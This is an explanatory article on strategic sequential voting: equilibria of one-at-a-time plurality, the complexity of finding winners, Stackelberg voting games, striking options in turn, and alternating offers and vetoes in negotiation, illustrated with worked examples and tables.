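The result also depends on the strength of the voters' preferences, even when their rankings and the voting order stay the same. Suppose they give their second choices 4 points instead of 6, which makes them top-bottom voters. After votes for A and B, voter 3 votes for her favourite because she prefers a three-way tie, worth 4.67, to a victory for A. Voter 2 can therefore safely vote for B, and voter 1 can vote for A. Everyone supports her favourite, and all three candidates tie.

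### A Condorcet winner who gets no votes

Desmedt and Elkind give another example with seven top-bottom voters. The first three to vote rank A over C over B, the next two rank B over C over A, and the last two rank C over B over A. Each voter values her first, second and third choices at 10, 4 and 0. Candidate C is the Condorcet winner, since she would beat A by four votes to three and B by five votes to two. In equilibrium, however, A and B tie with three votes each and C gets none.

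The table shows what A's supporters can achieve with different ballots, given the best responses of the others:

| A's three supporters | B's two supporters | C's two supporters | Result | Points for each A supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes for A | B, B | B, B | B wins 4–3 | 0 |
| Two votes for A, one abstention | A, B | B, B | A and B tie 3–3 | 5 |
| One vote for A or none, the rest abstain | B, B | C, C | B and C tie 2–2 | 2 |
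| At least one vote for C and none for B | Varies | Varies | C wins | 4 |

Ballots that include a vote for B never give A's supporters more than 4 points each, so the best they can do is two votes for A and one abstention.

If A received three votes, C's supporters could not overtake A by voting for C, so they would join B's supporters, and B would win. One of A's supporters must therefore abstain, even if voting is free. Because voting has a small cost, the first of them abstains, knowing that the next two will vote.

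One of B's supporters votes for A, the candidate she likes least, to pressure C's supporters into voting for B. If she and her ally both voted for B, A and B would have two votes each. C's supporters would then vote for C, creating a three-way tie worth 4.67 to each of B's supporters. When she votes for A instead, A has three votes and B has one. Two votes for C would now leave A the winner, so C's supporters vote for B to prevent this. The resulting tie between A and B is worth 5 to each of B's supporters.

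This result depends on A's supporters being willing to gamble. If they valued C at 6 points instead of 4, they would prefer a certain win for C to an even chance of A or B. The first two voters would abstain, the third would vote for C, and the Condorcet winner would win. In the original example, A has an even chance of winning despite losing to either rival in a two-way vote. Desmedt and Elkind left open whether the procedure can elect such a candidate outright.

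Gaining a vote can also hurt a candidate. In another example with four voters, voter 1 ranks A over C over B, voters 2 and 3 rank B over C over A, and voter 4 ranks C over A over B. Voter 3 is a top-bottom voter and the others are centrist. In equilibrium, voter 1 votes for A, voter 2 abstains, and voters 3 and 4 vote for C, who wins.

Voter 1's vote for A helps C by making A a threat to B's two supporters, voters 2 and 3. If both of them voted for B, voter 4 would vote for A to stop B from winning, and A and B would tie. Voter 2 prefers C to that tie, so she abstains. If voter 3 then voted for B, A would win, so he votes for C, and C wins outright. If voter 1 had voted for C instead, A would not have been a threat. Voters 2 and 3 would both have voted for B, voter 4 would have voted for C, and B and C would have tied.

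With two candidates, everyone who votes supports her favourite. But with three or more, a voter trying to predict the result cannot assume that others will vote sincerely, vote at all, or avoid the candidate they like least.

### How hard it is to find the winner

Desmedt and Elkind give two methods for finding the equilibrium, both based on backward induction. One goes through every possible sequence of ballots and is practical when there are few voters. With five voters and 50 candidates, there are 51⁵ (about 345 million) complete sequences, which a computer can handle.

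The other method, which also works for many other voting rules, tracks only how many votes each candidate has so far. It is practical when there are few candidates. With 100 voters and three candidates, it considers about 4.4 million combinations of a voter's turn and a tally. With 100 voters and 20 candidates, there are more than 10²³ combinations, and listing sequences of ballots is even less practical.

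Checking a guess at the equilibrium ballots of a sequential election is about as hard as finding them. In simultaneous voting, a computer can hold everyone else's ballot fixed and test whether any voter gains by changing hers. But in a sequential election, later voters respond to a change. Suppose the guess for the three-voter cycle is "B, B, abstain". To confirm that voter 1 has no better choice, the computer has to work out how voters 2 and 3 would respond to each of her other ballots. With 100 voters, checking the first ballot means solving elections with 99 voters.

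A list of ballots is therefore not a short proof that would place the problem in NP. Desmedt and Elkind showed that finding the winner is in PSPACE. They suspected that it was NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), and possibly as hard as any problem in PSPACE, but they could not prove even NP-hardness.

They did prove that for simultaneous voting with the same small cost of voting, deciding whether an equilibrium without randomising exists is NP-complete. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2014) filled a gap in their description of these equilibria and studied variants with different ways of breaking ties and with voters who prefer to be truthful when their vote makes no difference. Each problem it considered, such as whether a given candidate can win in some equilibrium, is either easy or NP-complete.

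### An election that encodes a logical formula

In September 2026, Elkind proved that the sequential problem is PSPACE-complete if voters have restricted ballots. Each voter may only abstain or vote for one of her top k candidates, where k can differ from voter to voter.

The proof turns any quantified Boolean formula into an election whose result shows whether the formula is true. The formula has variables x₁, x₂ and so on, followed by a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" holds if at least one of its parts is true.

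In equilibrium, either many candidates tie with one vote each, or a candidate called f wins alone. The formula is true exactly when the result is a tie.

**Variable voters** vote first. There is one for each variable, and they vote in the same order as the variables in the formula. Each can vote for her own variable candidate, which sets the variable to true, or abstain, which sets it to false. If there is a large tie, it includes the variable candidates who received a vote.

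The **clause voters**, one for each clause, vote next. Each has her own clause candidate, whom only she may vote for. She accepts the large tie by voting for this candidate. A single vote for f from any clause voter prevents the tie and makes f the sole winner.

**Guard voters** enforce these results by ensuring that a clause voter who votes for a variable candidate or abstains never gets a result she prefers to a victory for f. Without the guards, a clause voter could give a second vote to a variable candidate she likes and make that candidate win, because every candidate in the large tie has exactly one vote.

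The construction requires a clause voter to prefer the large tie to f exactly when her clause is true. Elkind achieves this through the averages that voters use to value ties. For example, in a formula with three variables and three clauses, the voter for the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" values f at 4. She values the variable candidates for x₁ and x₃ at 5, because setting these variables to true helps her clause, and the candidate for x₂ at 3, because setting x₂ to true hurts it. The values of the other candidates in the tie add up to half a point more than if each were worth 4.

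The tie is better than f if its members are worth more than 4 on average. The table adds up how far they are above or below 4 in total:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Clause | Variable candidates | Other candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false | False | −1 | +½ | −½ |
| False, false, false | True | 0 | +½ | +½ |
| True, true, false | True | +1 − 1 | +½ | +½ |
| True, true, true | True | +1 − 1 + 1 | +½ | +1½ |

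The total is negative only in the first row, where the clause is false. In general, suppose there are v variables and k clauses, t of the variables are true, and s parts of the clause are true. The clause voter then values f at v + 1 and the large tie at

v + 1 + (s − ½) / (t + 2k + 2).

The fraction is positive if at least one part of the clause is true and negative if none is. In the first row of the table, the tie has nine members and is worth about 3.94, so the clause voter prefers f.

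If some clause is false, its voter will not accept the tie, and f wins. If all the clauses are true, every clause voter accepts the tie, by backward induction. Once the others have accepted, the last clause voter can produce the tie by voting for her clause candidate, and she prefers the tie to f. The clause voter before her expects this and also accepts, and so on back to the first.

The variable voters' preferences turn their part of the election into the formula game. A voter whose variable has "there exists" in front of it gives f 0 points and some members of every large tie 1 point, so she prefers the tie. A voter whose variable has "for all" in front of it gives her own variable candidate 2 points, f 1 point and everyone else 0. With k clauses, a large tie is worth at most 3/(k + 1) to her, which is at most ¾ if there are at least three clauses, so she prefers f winning alone to the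 tie.

The "exists" voters therefore try to make all the clauses true, and the "for all" voters try to make one of them false. This makes finding the election's winners at least as hard as deciding whether the formula is true. The problem is also in PSPACE, so it is PSPACE-complete.

The proof also works when voting is free. The basic construction includes voters who are indifferent between candidates, but Elkind shows that small changes to the points make every ranking strict without changing the argument.

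Elkind's paper credits the construction to "Astra", most likely GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by its launch. Another paper from the same month, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026), credits GPT-6 Astra by its full name with finding a new voting rule and the proof that it works.

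The proof restricts which candidates each voter may vote for, so it does not settle the original question, in which every voter may vote for any candidate. The restriction matters because it leaves each variable voter with only two ballots, one for "true" and one for "false". Without it, a "for all" voter who wanted f to win could vote for f. Elkind strongly believes that the unrestricted problem is just as hard, but she expects its proof to be less elegant.

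## One-at-a-time voting under other voting rules

Committee members can also vote one at a time under rules other than plurality. For example, each member might read out a full ranking of the options, and the chair might add up the Borda points at the end. Xia and Conitzer (2010) studied such votes under voting rules in general in *Stackelberg Voting Games*. They named the game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm moves before another.

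In this game, each voter submits a ranking of all the options after seeing every earlier ballot. Nobody may abstain, a fixed procedure breaks any ties, and the voters have complete information. People vote one after another in Doodle polls and some company email surveys, as Meir and colleagues point out, but these voters rarely know each other's preferences so well. Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Paradoxes in Sequential Voting*, consider complete information more plausible for small committees.

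Because there are no lotteries and no voter ranks two options equally, the voters' rankings determine a single equilibrium winner. When voters can rank options equally, different equilibria can have different winners. *Sequential Voting with Confirmation Network*, a 2018 paper on a group electing one of its own members, allows such ties. In one of its examples, approval voting has two equilibria, and the most popular member wins in only one.

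Even two voters can produce a bad result. Suppose they choose between a, b and c by plurality, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 votes first and ranks c over a over b, while voter 2 ranks b over c over a. If voter 1 votes for c, voter 2 votes for b, and voter 1's least preferred option, b, wins the tie. Voter 1 therefore votes for a, which wins whatever voter 2 does, even though both voters prefer c to a.

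Both voters prefer c to a, but a promise by voter 2 to vote for c would not be credible, just like the threat to wreck a bill. Babichenko and colleagues credit the example to Xia and Conitzer.

### Replacing histories with tallies

With m options there are m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), so n voters can produce (m!)ⁿ complete sequences of ballots. As in sequential plurality, though, a computer can usually ignore who cast which ballot and track only how often each ranking has appeared.

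Xia and Conitzer's method applies backward induction to these tallies, from those with all n ballots back to the empty one. Write r(s) for the option that the rule elects from tally s, and W(s) for the equilibrium winner once the voting has reached s. Then W(s) is

- r(s), if s contains all n ballots
- otherwise, the option that the next voter ranks highest among W(s + b), for all the ballots b she could cast.

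The computer needs to keep only two neighbouring stages in memory. If the number of options is fixed, the running time is polynomial in the number of voters, but the exponent is large because a tally has a separate count for each ranking. There are six rankings of three options, 24 of four and 5,040 of seven.

Particular rules allow much shorter tallies. One count per option is enough for plurality, as before, and also for veto, which uses only the bottom of each ballot. For these two rules the time and memory grow roughly as nᵐ. The table shows the difference for 20 voters, counting the tallies at all stages of the vote:

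| Options | Complete sequences of ballots | Tallies of full rankings | Tallies for plurality or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 230,230 | 1,771 |
| 4 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 10,626 |
| 7 | 1.1 × 10⁷⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁵⁵ | 888,030 |

Some of the shorter tallies are also equivalent. In an example from Xia's *Strategic voting*, 160 people have voted by plurality and 20 have yet to vote. Option x has 80 votes, y has 70 and z has 10. Since z can no longer win, only x's ten-vote lead over y matters. A tally of 31, 21 and 0 would therefore lead to the same result however the remaining 20 people vote. In *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Xia and Conitzer studied how short such a summary can be under different rules if it must still determine the winner once the remaining votes are known.

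The nomination rule needs the shortest summary of all. It elects the first option, in a fixed order, that at least one voter has put at the top of her ballot. The computer needs to remember only the earliest option nominated so far, so there are just m possible states once voting has begun. For the two voters above, with alphabetical order, the whole calculation fits in a small table:

| Voter 1 nominates | Voter 2's best response | Winner |
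|---|---|---|
| a | any ballot | a |
| b | b or c | b |
| c | b | b |

Voter 1 prefers a to b, so she nominates a, and the outcome is again worse than c for both voters.

The problem stays easy under the nomination rule however many options there are. For plurality and many other common rules, Xia and Conitzer conjectured that it is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE when the number of options is unlimited. Elkind later made partial progress on a related question.

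### A winner near the bottom of almost every ranking

Much research on voting looks for rules that make it hard for a manipulator to compute a useful false ballot. Xia (2011), in *Computational Voting Theory*, asked why anyone should want to prevent strategic voting. One possible reason is that it leads to bad results. Voters' total benefit can't be calculated from rankings alone, so Xia and Conitzer judged results by the winner's position in the voters' rankings.

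Their main theorem depends on how large a group must be to control the result. The domination index of a voting rule for n voters is the smallest number q such that any ⌊n/2⌋ + q voters can elect any option they choose, however the others vote. An index of 1 means that every majority has this power. The index is 1 for any rule that always elects an option that a majority ranks first. Such rules include plurality, plurality with a runoff, and every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

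The theorem uses three groups of voters with identical preferences inside each group. Here ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down and ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up:

| Group, in voting order | Number of voters | With n = 11 and q = 1 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | ⌊n/2⌋ − q | 4 | c, d, a, b |
| Middle | 2q | 2 | a, b, c, d |
| Late | ⌈n/2⌉ − q | 5 | b, c, d, a |

In equilibrium, a wins, although only the two middle voters rank it first. The other nine voters rank it third or fourth out of four, and it would lose to either c or d by nine votes to two.

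The four early voters would like to elect c. Under plurality, however, if they all vote for c, the late voters can elect b, the early voters' worst option, with five votes. The early voters therefore vote for a, their second-worst option, because the two middle voters can then complete a majority of six.

The same profile works for any rule with an index of 1, however it breaks ties, and for any number of voters from five upwards. More options can be added directly after d in every ranking. With 100 options, all but two voters would rank the winner 99th or 100th, and the winner would lose head-to-head to every option except b.

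For a general index q, the theorem guarantees only that n − 2q voters rank the winner in their bottom two places, which can be a weak result. Under veto with 20 voters and four options, a group needs 16 members to be sure of electing any option. The four outsiders can give that option at most four vetoes, and the group can give each of the other three at least five. With 15 members, each option could get five vetoes, and the group could lose the tie-break. The index is therefore 6 and the middle group has 12 members, so 12 of the 20 voters rank the winner first, which makes it hard to call the winner a bad one.

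### When a majority cannot get what it prefers

The proof rules out every option but a. The early and middle voters form a majority that prefers a to b, which suggests that b cannot win. The middle and late voters form a majority that prefers b to both c and d, which suggests that neither can win.

But the early and late voters also form a majority, and they prefer c to a. If every majority could block an option when it preferred another, a could not win either. The members of a majority act separately, and the later ones may use the earlier ones' votes for their own purposes.

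Three voters can illustrate the difficulty. They vote by plurality, with ties again going to the first option in the alphabet:

- Voter 1: a, b, c
- Voter 2: c, a, b
- Voter 3: b, c, a

Voters 1 and 2 both prefer a to b, and together they could elect a. But if voter 1 votes for a, voter 2 votes for c. Voter 3 then votes for c too, because voting for b would create a three-way tie, which would elect a, her worst option. So c would win, and voter 1 likes c least. Voter 1 therefore votes for b, voter 3 does the same, and b wins.

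If voters 1 and 2 swap places, a wins. The voter who likes c best now goes first. If she votes for c, the next voter votes for b, which wins with the last voter's support. The first voter likes b least, so she votes for a instead, and the next voter, whose favourite is a, completes the majority.

Xia and Conitzer stated a condition based on this difference. Suppose a group is large enough to elect any option, and all its members prefer x to y. Then y cannot win if, whenever a member likes some option better than x, every member who votes before her also likes that option better than x. The condition fails in the original order of the three voters, because voter 2 likes c better than a but voter 1 does not, and it holds after the exchange.

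The argument for the condition uses backward induction over the members of the group. It starts with a plan that assigns them ballots that would together elect x. If all the earlier members have followed the plan, the last one can secure x, so she departs from it only for an option she likes better. By the condition, the earlier members also prefer that option to x. The second-to-last member therefore gets x or something better by following the plan, and the same holds for each member back to the first. Since the first member prefers x to y, the equilibrium winner cannot be y.

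The condition holds for both majorities used in the proof. The early voters rank c and d above a, and the middle voters rank nothing above a, so the early and middle voters together can block b. The middle voters rank a above b, and the late voters rank nothing above b, so the middle and late voters together can block c and d. The condition fails for the majority that would block a, because the late voters rank b above c and the early voters do not.

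### Stronger results for plurality

Under plurality, the example works without the two exceptional voters, for any even number of voters, with ties going to the first option in the alphabet. The first half to vote ranks the options c, d, a, b, and the second half ranks them b, c, d, a. As before, further options can go after d.

If everyone in the first half votes for a, it gets at least half of all the votes and wins, because it wins any tie. If even one of them votes for something else, the second half can elect b by voting for it together, because b wins a tie with every option except a. The first half is therefore choosing between a and b, and its members prefer a, so a wins. Every voter ranks a in one of the bottom two places. With 20 voters and ten options, all 20 prefer eight other options to a.

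Under the nomination rule, the same thing can happen with any number of voters from two up. Suppose the last voter ranks the options b, c, d, a, and all the others rank them c, d, a, b. The last voter will nominate b unless somebody has already nominated a, so one of the others nominates a.

Fixed tie-breaking is important in the plurality example, but Babichenko and colleagues show that it is not the only cause of such results. With three options, an option that everyone likes less than some other one cannot win or tie for first place under plurality with random tie-breaking, or under approval voting, where voters may support several options. With four options, approval voting with a fixed tie-break can elect such an option outright. If a lottery breaks ties, the option can tie for first place under plurality or approval voting, but they leave open whether it can win alone.

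They also show that a Condorcet winner can lose with only four voters. Suppose these vote by plurality, with the same alphabetical tie-break:

- Voter 1: a, c, b
- Voters 2 and 3: c, a, b
- Voter 4: b, c, a

Option c would beat either rival head-to-head by three votes to one. If voter 1 votes for her favourite, a, then voters 2 and 3 can elect c. Instead, she votes for b, her least favourite. If voters 2 and 3 then vote for c, voter 4 will vote for b, which wins a tie with c. To prevent this, voters 2 and 3 vote for a, which is elected because it wins a tie with b.

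### Random preferences

Xia and Conitzer also tested how strategic voting performs on average. They used plurality and veto because the short tallies made larger elections practical, with up to 20 voters and three to seven options. For each combination, they generated 25,000 sets of preferences in which every ranking was equally likely for each voter, then compared the equilibrium winner with the winner under sincere voting.

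On average, more voters preferred the equilibrium winner to the sincere winner than the reverse. The gap, counted as zero when the two winners were the same, was at most about 12 percentage points for plurality and 30 for veto. It generally shrank as the number of voters rose and was larger with more options.

The two winners were the same in roughly 40% to 90% of cases, and less often when there were more options. As the number of voters grew, the winners matched less often under plurality but more often under veto. Xia reports that other rules seemed to give similar results, but he was less confident in those results because only small elections were feasible to test.

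Sincere voting is a weak baseline for these two rules when there are few voters and many options. If five people vote sincerely by veto on seven options, at least two options receive no vetoes, and the tie-break determines which of them wins. Strategic voters can act on preferences that sincere veto ballots don't record. This may help explain why the advantage was larger under veto and grew with the number of options.

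Xia himself calls it debatable whether the equilibrium winner is better because more voters prefer it. Counting voters gives the same weight to one who gets her first choice instead of her second as to one who gets her last choice instead of her first. An average also reveals little about how often the winner is near the bottom of almost everyone's ranking.

Random rankings can show that the worst cases are not typical of all possible preferences, but not how common those cases are in real committees, where people often share opinions. The eleven-voter example consists of three blocs, and the voters within each bloc have identical rankings. The chance of drawing exactly these preferences at random is about one in 1.5 quadrillion, but a committee divided into three factions could have preferences much closer to them.

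However, similar preferences do not always make strategic voting more harmful. *Sequential Elimination Voting Games* (2022) studied a procedure in which participants take turns eliminating options. Strategic voting did much less damage on average than in the worst case, and this effect was stronger when preferences were correlated.

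## Procedures in which participants reject options in turn

Predicting the winner can take a very long search when people vote one at a time for the options they want. It is much easier when they take turns rejecting options until one is left, because a shortcut finds the equilibrium winner directly from their rankings.

### Striking out options one by one

The economist Dennis Mueller proposed voting by veto in 1978 for groups that have to divide a sum of money. As de Almeida and colleagues (2019) explain in *Sequential Voting by Veto*, each member first makes one proposal, and the status quo is added to the list. The members then take turns, in random order, striking out one option each, and the last option left wins. Under the scoring rule also known as veto, by contrast, an option can still win after several members vote against it.

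Members have a reason to make proposals that others find acceptable. Suppose there are two members. If member 1's proposal is worse than the status quo for member 2, it is her last choice of the three options, and she can stop it with one strike. If both members prefer both proposals to the status quo, whoever strikes first gets her own proposal. She strikes the other proposal, and the second member must then choose between the first member's proposal and the status quo. Since members don't know the striking order when they make their proposals, each should offer the other something better than the status quo.

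The general version has m options and a fixed list of m − 1 turns, and the same person may have several turns. *Sequential Elimination Voting Games* recommends this kind of procedure when a few people are choosing among many options, because nobody has to write down a full ranking.

Suppose three voters strike in the order 1, 2, 3, with these rankings:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d
- Voter 2: c, d, b, a
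- Voter 3: c, a, b, d

If each voter sincerely strikes the remaining option she likes least, voter 1 strikes d, voter 2 strikes a, voter 3 strikes b, and c wins. But voter 1 can do better by striking c. If voter 2 then struck b or d, voter 3 would make a the winner, and a is the option voter 2 likes least. Voter 2 therefore strikes a, voter 3 strikes d, and b wins.

A shortcut for finding the equilibrium outcome is to reverse the order of turns and let everyone strike sincerely. Voter 3 strikes d, voter 2 strikes a, voter 1 strikes c, and b wins, as in equilibrium. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, credits this method to a 1983 book by Hervé Moulin and informally explains why it works. The last voter will certainly strike her least preferred option if it is still there, so earlier voters can strike something else, even if they dislike that option too.

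### Why reversing the order works

A proof by induction on the number of options makes this precise. With two options there is only one turn, so reversing the order changes nothing. If the method works for m − 1 options, it can be applied to a game with m options after the first voter strikes one. The later voters will then reach the same result as they would by striking sincerely in reverse order.

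To see what the first voter can achieve, suppose the later voters do this on the full list, before she strikes anything. They have m − 2 turns, so two options, y and z, survive.

Now suppose she strikes some option x first. The later voters strike the same options as before until one of them would have struck x. That voter strikes another option instead, which replaces x as the missing option. At every point, the options left are those in the imagined game minus one, so only y or z can be left at the end.

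If the first voter strikes y, z wins, because none of the later voters would have struck y anyway. If she strikes z, y wins. She can get whichever of the two she prefers, but nothing else. The result is the same in the reversed order, where she moves last and strikes the one she likes less. This completes the induction. In the example, the later voters would leave b and c, and voter 1 prefers b, so b wins.

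With 20 options, backward induction may require checking about a million sets of remaining options, while the reversed game takes only 19 strikes.

The method has several other consequences:

- If the list of turns reads the same in both directions, such as 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, strategic and sincere play elect the same option.
- A voter with q turns never gets one of her q last choices. In the reversed game, each of her strikes removes one of them, unless they have all gone already.
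- If some voters always strike sincerely, the winner can be found by taking all their turns first, in the actual order, and then the strategic voters' turns in reverse. A single manipulator with one turn therefore chooses between the two options that the others would leave.

Protecting voters from their last choices can conflict with majority rule. De Almeida and colleagues give an example in which three voters rank four options, from best to worst, as abdc, bcda and cadb. Each voter has a different last choice, so they strike c, a and b, whatever order they vote in, and d wins. Yet d would lose a head-to-head vote against any of the other options by two to one.

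### How much strategic play costs

*Sequential Elimination Voting Games* measures the quality of a result by its Borda score. In the first example, the sincere winner c has 7 points and the equilibrium winner b has 4, a ratio of 1.75, which is the largest possible for three voters with one turn each.

In general, suppose there are n voters and m options, and nobody has more than q turns. The option with the highest Borda score can have up to

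n − 1 + (q − 1)/(m − 1)

times the score of the equilibrium winner. But this comparison can blame strategic voting for a limitation of the procedure itself. In the worst case, the option with the highest score is among the q last choices of someone with q turns, so sincere voters would not elect it either. The sincere winner is a fairer standard, and its score can be at most

((n − 1)(m − 1) + q)/m

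times that of the equilibrium winner. Both limits are close to the number of voters when there are many options.

The averages are much better. The table gives the results for five voters and ten options, using four different lists of turns:

| Comparison with the equilibrium winner's score | Worst-case limit | Average with random rankings | Average with correlated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option with the highest score | 4.1 to 4.2 | 1.05 to 1.10 | about 1.03 |
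| Sincere winner | 3.8 to 3.9 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

When the voters' rankings were very similar, sincere and strategic play both elected the option with the highest Borda score in every sample.

A ratio below 1 means that strategic play helped. This must happen for some lists of turns, because reversing the list swaps the sincere and strategic winners. If the voters in the first example strike in the order 3, 2, 1, sincere play elects b and strategic play elects c.

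These figures depend on Borda scores, which treat every step in a ranking as equally important. If one voter could care arbitrarily more about the result than another, the possible loss would have no limit.

### Two parties striking in turn

Some arbitration agencies let the two parties to a dispute choose an arbitrator by taking turns to strike names from a list. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2012), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, call this procedure alternate strikes. The equilibrium result is efficient, meaning that no other name on the list is better for both parties. If the number of names is odd, each party also gets an arbitrator at least as good for it as the middle name in its own ranking.

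But a name that neither party wants can still affect who wins. Suppose the parties have these rankings, and party 2 strikes first:

- Party 1: a, b, c, d
- Party 2: c, b, d, a

Without d on the list, party 1 strikes c and party 2 strikes a in the reversed game, so b wins. Adding d gives party 2 two turns. In the reversed game, party 2 then strikes a, party 1 has to use its only strike on d, and party 2 strikes b. Party 2's favourite, c, wins, although both parties rank b second and neither would choose d over b or c.

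If party 1 struck first, b would win even with d on the list. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) notes that the possible equilibrium results of alternate strikes are the winners of another rule, veto by consumption. Under that rule, both parties use up their least preferred options at the same speed, and the last option to disappear wins. In the example, b and c disappear together.

According to de Clippel and colleagues, the economist Nejat Anbarci introduced alternating offers and vetoes because of this sensitivity to bad options. In that procedure, the parties propose options instead of striking them.

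### Negotiating by offers and vetoes

Anbarci (1993), in *Noncooperative Foundations of the Area Monotonic Solution*, described the basic game. Party 1 offers one of the options. If party 2 accepts, the negotiation ends with that option. If party 2 refuses, the option is no longer available, and party 2 offers one of the remaining options. They continue taking turns in this way. In Anbarci's version, the parties end up with no agreement if they refuse every option.

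*Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (Erlich, Hazon and Kraus, 2018) studies the case in which both parties prefer every option to no agreement, so they adopt the last option left. It also assumes that neither party ranks two options equally. Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024) extended this work in a paper of the same title and added an experiment with human negotiators.

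Each party can rule out roughly the lower half of its ranking by refusing offers. With m options, the parties can refuse at most m − 1 offers before only one option is left. If m is odd, each party receives (m − 1)/2 of these offers. If m is even, the party that makes the first offer receives m/2 − 1, and the other party receives m/2.

A party that receives k offers can prevent any of its k least-preferred options from winning. It refuses those options, accepts any better one, and offers only better ones. If the parties refuse every offer, the other party must have used all k of its offers on those least-preferred options, so the remaining option is a better one. This strategy works even if the party does not know the other's ranking.

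Suppose two parties are negotiating over six options:

- Party 1: o₆, o₅, o₄, o₃, o₂, o₁
- Party 2: o₁, o₃, o₂, o₆, o₄, o₅

If party 1 opens, it can refuse two offers and party 2 can refuse three. Party 1 can therefore rule out o₂ and o₁, and party 2 can rule out o₆, o₄ and o₅, so the result has to be o₃.

Together, the parties can always refuse m − 1 offers, so exactly one of the m options remains if their lower parts do not overlap. If the lower parts share some options, the number remaining is one more than the number shared, and the outcome then depends on which offers the parties make.

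### What to offer and when to accept

Erlich and colleagues found a pair of simple rules that form a subgame-perfect equilibrium:

- **Offering:** If some option is in both parties' lower parts, offer it. Otherwise, offer the option that the other party likes least.
- **Responding:** Work out which option would be left if you refused this offer and both parties then followed the offering rule and refused every offer. Accept the current offer if it is at least as good for you as that option.

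After each refusal, the parties work out their lower parts again from the options that are left. In the six-option example, the rules lead to this negotiation:

| Round | Party making the offer | Offer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party 1 | o₅ | Party 2 refuses |
| 2 | Party 2 | o₁ | Party 1 refuses |
| 3 | Party 1 | o₄ | Party 2 refuses |
| 4 | Party 2 | o₂ | Party 1 refuses |
| 5 | Party 1 | o₆ | Party 2 refuses |
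| 6 | Party 2 | o₃ | Party 1 accepts |

In one equilibrium, party 1 offers its three favourite options, and party 2 refuses them all. In a quicker equilibrium, party 1 offers o₃ immediately, and party 2 accepts because refusing would lead to o₆, which it likes less.

The offering rule starts with options in the lower part of both parties' rankings because neither party wants to use a refusal on them. Suppose party 2 moves o₆ up one place, so its ranking is o₁, o₃, o₆, o₂, o₄, o₅. Now o₂ is in the lower part of both rankings, and either o₃ or o₆ could still win. Party 1 prefers o₆ to o₃.

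If party 1 offers o₂ first, party 2 has to refuse it. Party 1 still has two refusals, enough to rule out o₁ and o₃, so o₆ wins. But if party 1 starts with o₅, party 2 refuses it and offers o₂. Party 1 has to use one of its refusals on o₂ and can no longer rule out both o₁ and o₃, so o₃ wins.

Erlich and colleagues prove by induction on the number of options that neither party can gain by departing from the rules. The responding rule is easier to prove because a refusal leads to a shorter negotiation whose result the responding party already knows, so it only has to compare that result with the offer. For the offering rule, they count how many more offers each party can make before a given option falls into that party's own lower part. This shows that no other offer can lead to a result the offering party prefers.

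The rules also make the equilibrium quicker to compute. With m options, searching the whole game tree takes at least 2ᵐ steps. An earlier method, in Anbarci's *Finite Alternating-Move Arbitration Schemes and the Equal Area Solution* (2006), takes at least on the order of m² steps because it has to find all the efficient options at each point. Erlich and colleagues follow only one line of play and track where the two lower parts overlap, which takes time proportional to m.

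### Reading the result from two rankings

Someone who only wants to know the result does not even need to work out the offers. Erlich and colleagues proved that it is always one of the options selected by Rational Compromise, a bargaining rule that Özgür Kıbrıs and Murat Sertel had studied. The rule goes down both rankings one place at a time and stops as soon as at least one option appears in both top parts. For the original six-option example, it works like this:

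| Places counted | Party 1's top options | Party 2's top options | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o₆ | o₁ | None |
| 2 | o₆, o₅ | o₁, o₃ | None |
| 3 | o₆, o₅, o₄ | o₁, o₃, o₂ | None |
| 4 | o₆, o₅, o₄, o₃ | o₁, o₃, o₂, o₆ | o₃ and o₆ |

Rational Compromise therefore returns o₃ and o₆. It never returns more than two options, because each step adds only one option to each party's top part.

With two voters, this is the same as Bucklin voting, which first counts everyone's first choices. If no option has a majority, it adds second choices, then third choices, and so on until one does. A majority of two voters is both of them, so an option has a majority exactly when it is in the top part of both voters' rankings.

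The connection with the negotiation comes from the options that the parties cannot rule out. If party 1 opens in the example, it can refuse only two offers, so its top four options remain acceptable. Party 2 can refuse three, so it can hold out for one of its top three. The only option in both groups is o₃. If party 2 opens, the numbers are reversed, and the only option in both groups is o₆. Opening is a disadvantage here because the party that opens has one fewer refusal.

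The advantage switches to the other party if the number of options is odd. Suppose we add a seventh option, o₇, that both parties rank last. Rational Compromise still returns o₃ and o₆. But the party that opens can now offer o₇, which the other party refuses. That leaves the original six options, with the other party opening.

| Number of options | Party 1 opens | Party 2 opens |
|---|---|---|
| Six | o₃ | o₆ |
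| Seven, including o₇ | o₆ | o₃ |

The same pattern holds in general. If Rational Compromise returns one option, that option is the result, regardless of which party goes first. If it returns two, the party that goes first gets the one it prefers when the total number of options is odd, and the other party gets the one it prefers when the total is even.

To see why, suppose the rule stops after v places and returns two options. The two top parts together contain 2v − 2 different options. The parties first take turns offering the options in neither top part, and refuse them all. This leaves an even number of options, so the party whose turn it is to offer has one fewer refusal than the other. This is the party that opened the negotiation if the total number of options was even, and the other party if it was odd.

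### How well the procedure handles bad options

In the arbitrator example, Rational Compromise returns only b, because both parties rank it second. Under alternating offers and vetoes, b therefore wins whichever party moves first and whether or not d is on the list, so Party 2 can no longer use d to get its favourite, c.

If party 1 opens, adding o₇ changes the result from o₃ to o₆, even though both parties rank o₇ last. This procedure can therefore be sensitive to bad options, like alternate strikes, although De Clippel and colleagues write that it is not. A party that knows it will open may want to add a useless option to the list or remove one.

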